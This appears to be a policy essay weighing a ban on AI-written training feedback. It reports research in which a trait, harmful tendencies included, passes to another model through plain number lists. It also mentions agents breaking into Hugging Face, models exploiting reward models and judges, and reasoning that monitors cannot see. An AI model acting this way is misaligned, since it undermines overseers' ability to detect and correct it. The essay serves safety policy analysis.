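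One argument against AI-written training data is that a model's preferences can carry over to another model trained on its output, even when the output doesn't mention them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list, then trained another copy of the original model on the numbers. When they asked for its favorite animal, the copy's answer was "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

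The same thing happened with a dangerous trait. The researchers had a model with harmful tendencies write the numbers, then removed those with obvious bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the rest gave harmful answers to ordinary questions about 10% of the time. A person reading the remaining numbers would not have recognized anything harmful in them.

The effect depended on both models having started from the same model, or nearly the same one. When the model that wrote the data and the model trained on it came from different families, the trait generally didn't pass between them. This suggests having a different company's model, or at least one with different pretraining, write the data, which would be much less burdensome than a human-only rule. This precaution might not prevent ordinary copying, in which one model learns another's visible mistakes.

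Anthropic's advice experiment met the condition for hidden transfer because Claude Sonnet 4 was trained on data that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. The trained model behaved much better on the tests, but it could still have picked up or kept a trait that nobody tested for. That possibility is the strongest reason to worry about a long chain of models training their successors.

AI preference labels are probably less risky than AI-written examples, because a choice between A and B contains far less information than a page of text. A human-only rule would keep both out of training, except where labelers secretly used a chatbot.

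### Why AI feedback works at all

To explain how a model can improve by learning from its own judgments, Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, proposes that a pretrained model has learned more about human values than its ordinary answers reflect. Pretraining rewards it for predicting text, most of which has nothing to do with ethics. Under this hypothesis, a written principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" brings out the relevant knowledge, and training then makes the model use it.

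Young represents each answer as a point in a space and true safety as a direction in that space. The untrained model favors answers in direction w, and a constitution favors answers in direction v. Training on the constitution's judgments changes the model's direction to:

new direction = w + λv

Here λ measures how strongly training moves the model. In a simplified two-dimensional example, safety points along (1, 0). The untrained model's direction is (0.1, 0.995), which has only a small safety component. The constitution's direction is (0.95, 0.31), which is close to the safety direction. With λ = 1, the new direction is (1.05, 1.305). Scaled to length 1, it has a safety component of 0.63, up from 0.1.

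The same calculation shows how a bad constitution can make a model less safe. If its direction were (−0.8, 0.6), the safety component would fall to −0.40, and the model would favor unsafe answers. Young warns that this could happen by accident, for instance with a principle against being "preachy". Bai and colleagues added a similar principle to stop their model from lecturing, apparently with good results, so developers would need to test such wording instead of simply avoiding it.

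Even a perfect constitution can't bring out knowledge that the model lacks. When the model chooses between two answers, its expected loss of safety compared with a perfect judge is at least:

(1 − ρ)σ / √π

In this formula, σ is how much the safety of answers varies, and ρ is how closely the model's internal representation of safety matches actual safety. If ρ is 0.9, the loss is about 0.06σ. If ρ is 0.5, it is about 0.28σ. More AI labeling won't reduce this loss, but a better judge would, which fits Google's finding that larger models made better labelers. Human-only training has much the same limit where labels are sparse, because its reward model usually starts as a pretrained model too.

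According to Young, human feedback remains necessary for subjects that pretraining covers poorly, such as new ethical dilemmas, the norms of particular cultures, and values that have changed since the data was collected. This supports using people for selected cases, but not for labeling common requests that any recent model can judge, such as how to hack a neighbor's wifi.

No new experiments support the theory, and its assumptions are strong. It works best for qualities such as honesty, where more is always better. It breaks down for qualities such as caution, where a model can have so little that it helps criminals or so much that it turns away nurses. We can therefore learn little from the theory about the balance that OpenAI's experiment measured.

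### What older results can tell us about frontier models

None of these experiments compares two current frontier models that differ only in who supplied the safety labels. A good test would train two versions of the same model, one using human labels and a reward model, and the other using people and AI judges working together. The teams training them would have the same written policy, prompts, budget and deadline. Testers would then measure unsafe answers and needless refusals separately, and check how each version behaved as an agent on long tasks.

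Without such a test, the older results are most useful for ordinary chatbot harms. The companies used different models, instructions and evaluators, but AI feedback did well against human labels in each comparison. Judge models have since become much better, and it would be surprising if they were worse than crowdworkers at recognizing a threat or a request to break into a house. But the old gaps are a poor guide to the size of any difference today. AI feedback's 12-point advantage in Google's comparison came from a small model and noisy human labels, and a frontier developer with a skilled team might find almost no difference.

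The older results are much weaker evidence about severe harms and agents. OpenAI's human-trained model was the safest in its tests, and a few extra refusals are worth accepting where one mistake could kill thousands of people. Newer models are also better at finding weaknesses in any judge. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning. That makes it harder for a person or a judge model to tell from the text why the model acted as it did.

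A developer could cheaply fill part of this gap by repeating the *Constitutional AI* experiment on a recent mid-sized model, using well-trained human labelers and giving the labelers and the AI the same instructions. The results would give legislators much better evidence than they have now.

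## Could a ban make the world safer even if each model were less safe?

A ban on AI improving AI could make the world safer, even if it left each model less safe, if it slowed the growth of AI's abilities enough to outweigh the worse training. A broad ban might do this, but a human-only rule for feedback and red-teaming probably wouldn't on its own, because it would slow safety training at least as much as work on capabilities. Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about whether a broad ban should exempt safety work.

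### The case for a broad ban

People who want a ban mostly worry about losing control of AI systems that design their own successors, not about how often a chatbot gives a bad answer. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, writes in the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that if AI systems can improve themselves or build their successors, "we will lose our ability to monitor, understand or control them". In *A Narrow Path*, Miotti and colleagues similarly want the feedback loops of AIs improving AIs to remain "slow and supervisable, understandable and manageable by humans", according to *Note 1* (2024), a short critique of their plan.

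AI feedback is part of that loop because developers use it both to teach models to refuse harmful requests and to make them more capable. A judge model that can score an answer about poisons against a checklist can also score a legal brief or a research plan. The Future of Life Institute cites a METR report as evidence that AI has nearly doubled the speed of Anthropic's development work. That figure isn't specific to feedback, and much of the gain may come from AI-written code, so we can't use it to estimate how much a ban on AI feedback alone would slow development.

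Slower progress would limit the damage a badly trained model could do. A chatbot from 2022 with no safety training could have given dangerous medical advice, but it couldn't have broken into Hugging Face, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Researchers would also have longer with each generation of models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that when development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each model for safety work before newer systems replace it.

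*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, would restrict research as well as computing power, because better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could do with one chip what once took 27. A better way of training on AI feedback could be one of those improvements.

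Supporters also have a good argument against exempting safety work. Suppose a developer spends a month building a better judge model and uses it to score refusals. This counts as safety work, but the developer now knows how to build better judges for everything else. The AI Futures Project, in its proposals for slowing American AI companies, *How to pace the US frontier*, expects regulators to struggle to separate safety research from capability research, because companies know far more about the work and most projects mix the two. *Note 1* opposes the ban in *A Narrow Path*, but its warning that labs would have "extraordinary incentives" to push against the limit applies at least as well to an exemption.

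### The case against it

The most immediate danger is that developers would cut safety training but keep the rest of their training, since a human-only rule would still allow automatic checks of code and mathematics. *Against racing to AGI* argues that fierce competition already encourages companies to put most of their human and AI labor into capabilities. If safety labels cost a hundred times as much, companies would have another reason to buy fewer of them. However, a company that sells to banks and hospitals also has a commercial incentive to keep its models safe.

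Flaws in models already in use would also take longer to fix. Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one of every million. If the developer takes 60 days to fix this with human labels instead of 3 days with AI labels, the chatbot will give that advice about 57,000 more times. An exemption for urgent fixes would solve much of the problem, but developers would then have a reason to call most fixes urgent.

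A national ban could also move the work abroad. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would take around six months to catch up if American companies paused. The AI Futures Project puts America's present lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. Neither estimate fits a human-only rule very well, since American companies would slow down rather than stop.

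Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a pause partly on these grounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", and he believes that with the right choices developers can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. But they agree that speed matters. Amodei had written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

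Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, thinks people are too quick to assume that rivals will never cooperate. His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives an example with two countries. If either rushes to build superintelligence, the chance of extinction is 50% or 60%, depending on which country gets there first. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%. Each country may do better by rushing if the other rushes, and by holding back if the other holds back. A ban that both joined could therefore be fairly stable, whereas a ban in only one country would be a gamble on how the other responds.

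A temporary ban could also make the world less safe if rapid progress followed its end. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that limits on training compute lead to rapid progress later only if they end or fail suddenly and developers can catch up to where they would have been. After a human-only rule ended, developers could partly catch up very quickly, since a judge model could relabel millions of old comparisons within days.

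### Putting the disagreement into numbers

The expected harm from AI over some fixed period, such as a year, is:

expected harm = N × p × D

Here N is the number of times people use AI models, p is the chance of a serious failure in each use, and D is the average damage per failure. If a ban doubles p, it has to cut N × D by more than half to make the world safer.

The table compares four policies, with every quantity set to 1 for a world without a ban. The numbers are invented.

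| Policy | Use (N) | Chance of failure (p) | Damage (D) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human-only rule that barely slows progress | 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.62 |
| Broad ban without a safety exemption | 0.7 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Broad ban with a safety exemption that nobody abuses | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

In this example, the broad ban makes the world safer even though each model fails twice as often. Exempting safety work from the ban halves the remaining expected harm. If developers abuse the exemption to do capability work, N × D will rise from 0.35 back toward 1. But the exemption remains the better choice until N × D passes 0.70, when the abuse would have undone more than half of the slowdown's reduction in N × D. So the exemption may still be better than a strict ban even if companies would cheat, as the ban's supporters expect.

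The broad ban in the table removes 30% of use, but the result could reverse if those users switch to developers outside the ban. If the outside models fail twice as often as today's and do as much damage per failure, they would add 0.3 × 2 × 1 = 0.60. That would bring the total to 1.30, which is worse than having no ban.

Google's experiment in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* gives a fair illustration of p for insults and everyday bad advice. Its model trained with AI feedback gave harmful answers 12% of the time and its model trained with human feedback 24%. On those figures, a human-only rule would double the chance of such failures, but the doubling doesn't apply to catastrophes.

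Google's raters judged single answers from a small chatbot. A harmful answer can fall short of enabling much damage, and a catastrophe also requires a model with dangerous knowledge or the ability to act on its own. Someone who wants help with a weapon will also ask more than once. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would get at least one harmful answer 72% of the time from the AI-trained model and 94% of the time from the human-trained one. The human-trained model's failure rate would then be 1.3 times the other's, down from twice on a single attempt.

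A human-only rule could even reduce p if the results of OpenAI's experiment held for the most dangerous requests. In that experiment, the model trained on human labels gave no unsafe answers, while the one trained with AI-graded rules gave unsafe answers 2.7% of the time.

Averages also hide the failures that matter most. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety claims have to cover the worst cases, so the 0.1% of tests that a model fails are more informative than its 99.9% score. Two models could both give harmful answers 12% of the time, even if one is only rude and the other occasionally explains how to make a virus more contagious.

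Some disasters could also be so large that society would never recover from the first one. If people use AI 10 billion times and each use has a one-in-a-billion chance of starting such a disaster, the chance that it happens is more than 99.99%. Halving either the use or the failure rate only lowers this to 99.3%. To make the disaster unlikely, developers would have to make failures hundreds of times rarer, or wait to build models capable of causing it until they knew how to make failures that rare. People who expect this kind of disaster have good reason to care more about delay than about a modest difference in the quality of safety training.

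### What a delay would be worth

Delay would also postpone any benefits of advanced AI. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at around 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both risks, he estimates that a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for at least a few years.

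The larger someone thinks the risk from AI is, the more they should be willing to accept worse safety training in exchange for reducing it. In an example that the AI Futures Project calls highly uncertain, the chance of an AI takeover is 75% if development continues at full speed and 40% under well-designed regulation. Someone who believes numbers like these could accept considerably worse chatbots for a reduction of 35 percentage points, while someone who puts the risk at 1% has at most one point to gain.

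The answer also depends on whether researchers could use the extra time well without help from AI. Carlsmith thinks the main purpose of slowing down is to do safety research on real AI systems, including research done by AI. On his view, a ban that doubled the available time but halved the speed of safety research would gain nothing.

Scher and colleagues expect much less from such research. They warn that early AIs doing it might be too weak to solve the problem or might be untrustworthy, and call relying on them "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". They would rather stop for decades if necessary. If they are right, a ban that keeps AI out of safety research gives up little.

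### How developers would probably respond

The safest response to a human-only rule would be to wait for the human labels, and leading developers sometimes accept delays. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported one in November. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, describes it as a six-week delay to a pretraining run, during which Anthropic's research continued. Using his own model, he estimates that it delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. A company waiting for labels could similarly keep working on its next model, so even a long wait might slow progress very little.

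A developer might instead release fewer models, since each release needs new labels and another round of human red-teaming. Users and testers would have longer to find the flaws in each model, but each new model would be a bigger jump in ability. The developer might also keep its strongest models for its own staff, who could use them to design the next generation before outsiders had tested the current one. There is little direct evidence on whether labeling costs affect release schedules, and competitors would pressure any developer that fell behind.

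Large developers would have little reason to collect less safety data on ordinary chatbot conversations, because human comparisons of short answers are cheap. They would be more likely to cut labeling for long agent tasks and for subjects that need scarce experts, where each label costs far more. Failures in those areas can do the most damage, so a safety dataset could lose its most important part while staying almost as large.

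Developers would almost certainly use reward models more, because the human-only rule allows them. The weaknesses that Meta and Anthropic found in their reward models would then matter more, because using one set of human labels for more training gives the main model more chances to exploit those weaknesses.

A developer's cheapest response would be to stockpile AI labels before the ban began. The AI Futures Project warns that companies facing a pause might generate data in advance. At less than a cent each, 100 million AI labels would cost under $1 million, and a developer could produce them between the law's passage and the day it took effect. Preference labels become less useful as models change, but example answers and stories about well-behaved AIs would probably stay useful longer. Developers could also start from a model already trained on AI feedback.

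If a ban allowed old data, safety training might hold up fairly well at first, but so would capability training. If the ban excluded old data, inspectors would have to work out who or what had labeled each old dataset, including those that people and models had labeled together. The law would need to settle whether old data was allowed before companies had time to stockpile it.

### Narrower rules

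Some of these problems come from banning AI feedback outright. Narrower rules could keep more of the safety work, though inspectors could check compliance with some much more easily than with others.

| Rule | What it preserves | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI may test models but not train them | Automated audits and attacks used for testing | Search the training data for material from AI tests |
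| People approve a sample of AI labels | AI feedback at full scale | Label part of the sample again |
| People label the hard cases | Most AI feedback | Count the human labels and examine how the developer chose the cases |
| Companies reserve computing power for safety | AI safety work within the reserved share | Read the published code and results, and audit the exceptions |
| New models wait before helping to build others | AI feedback from older models | Check which model did what work, and when |

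Letting AI test models but not train them would keep the AI work that people would find hardest to take over, such as reading tens of thousands of agent transcripts. But OpenAI could no longer train its models on GPT-Red's attacks, and people would have to write the training examples to fix each weakness an audit found. Inspectors could easily find AI transcripts copied into the training data, but not reworded ones.

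Checking a sample of AI labels would take very little work. For a dataset of 1.5 million comparisons, a 1% sample would contain 15,000 comparisons and take about 500 hours to review. If reviewers found no labels in the sample that rewarded dangerous medical advice, for example, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one label in 5,000 did so. That would still allow up to 300 such labels in the full dataset, so a developer should check more of the labels on dangerous subjects. Reviewers should also make their own choice before they see the AI's, because people tend to trust an AI verdict too much. Inspectors could then repeat a few hundred of the reviews to check that the developer had done them honestly, provided the reviewers hadn't secretly used a chatbot.

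Sending only hard cases to people has better experimental support. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2024) collected human and AI labels for the same 10,000 comparisons and trained a model to predict which mixture would produce the best reward model. These mixtures worked better than either kind of label alone. Prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity benefited most from human labels. Google had found no benefit from combining the two kinds of label in an earlier experiment, so which cases go to people probably matters a lot.

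If a developer sent a tenth of its 1.5 million comparisons to people, the human labels would cost between $150,000 and $1.5 million. The main weakness is that people would never see the cases where the AI judge was confident but wrong. Sending them a random sample of the supposedly easy cases as well would catch some of these mistakes. A regulator would find it simpler to require a minimum share of human labels than to define a "hard" case, though a company could meet the minimum by sending people whatever was cheapest to label.

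The AI Futures Project would avoid much of the argument over what counts as safety research by making companies publish it. Under its main proposal, companies would eventually spend at least 25% of their computing power on safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would fund all of the work and share the benefits with its competitors. The required share would start at about 5%, low enough that little would go wrong if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

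Publication works better for research than for everyday safety training. Companies wouldn't want to publish code that revealed how their latest models work, so they might do their safety experiments on less relevant systems. Publishing successful attacks or detailed labels about dangerous viruses would also help the people the safety training is supposed to stop. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve redactions, but for red-teaming the redactions might cover most of the useful material.

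Amodei's November essay proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. Developers could keep using older models as judges during the wait, so they would lose far less AI feedback than under a human-only rule.

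The delay would be modest. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He expects the 14-day version to delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from a forecasting model with very uncertain results. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much less impressed by the 14-day promise. He had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says the promise amounts to slowing to 85.

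Amodei's wording restricts only work that improves capabilities, so a developer could presumably use its newest model immediately to judge answers about weapons or suicide. But training runs that reward both safety and usefulness would be as hard to classify under this wording as under SB 27. The AI Futures Project suggests a wait of about nine months, which would slow progress more. It would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. Developers would then have to train their newest models with judges at least nine months out of date.
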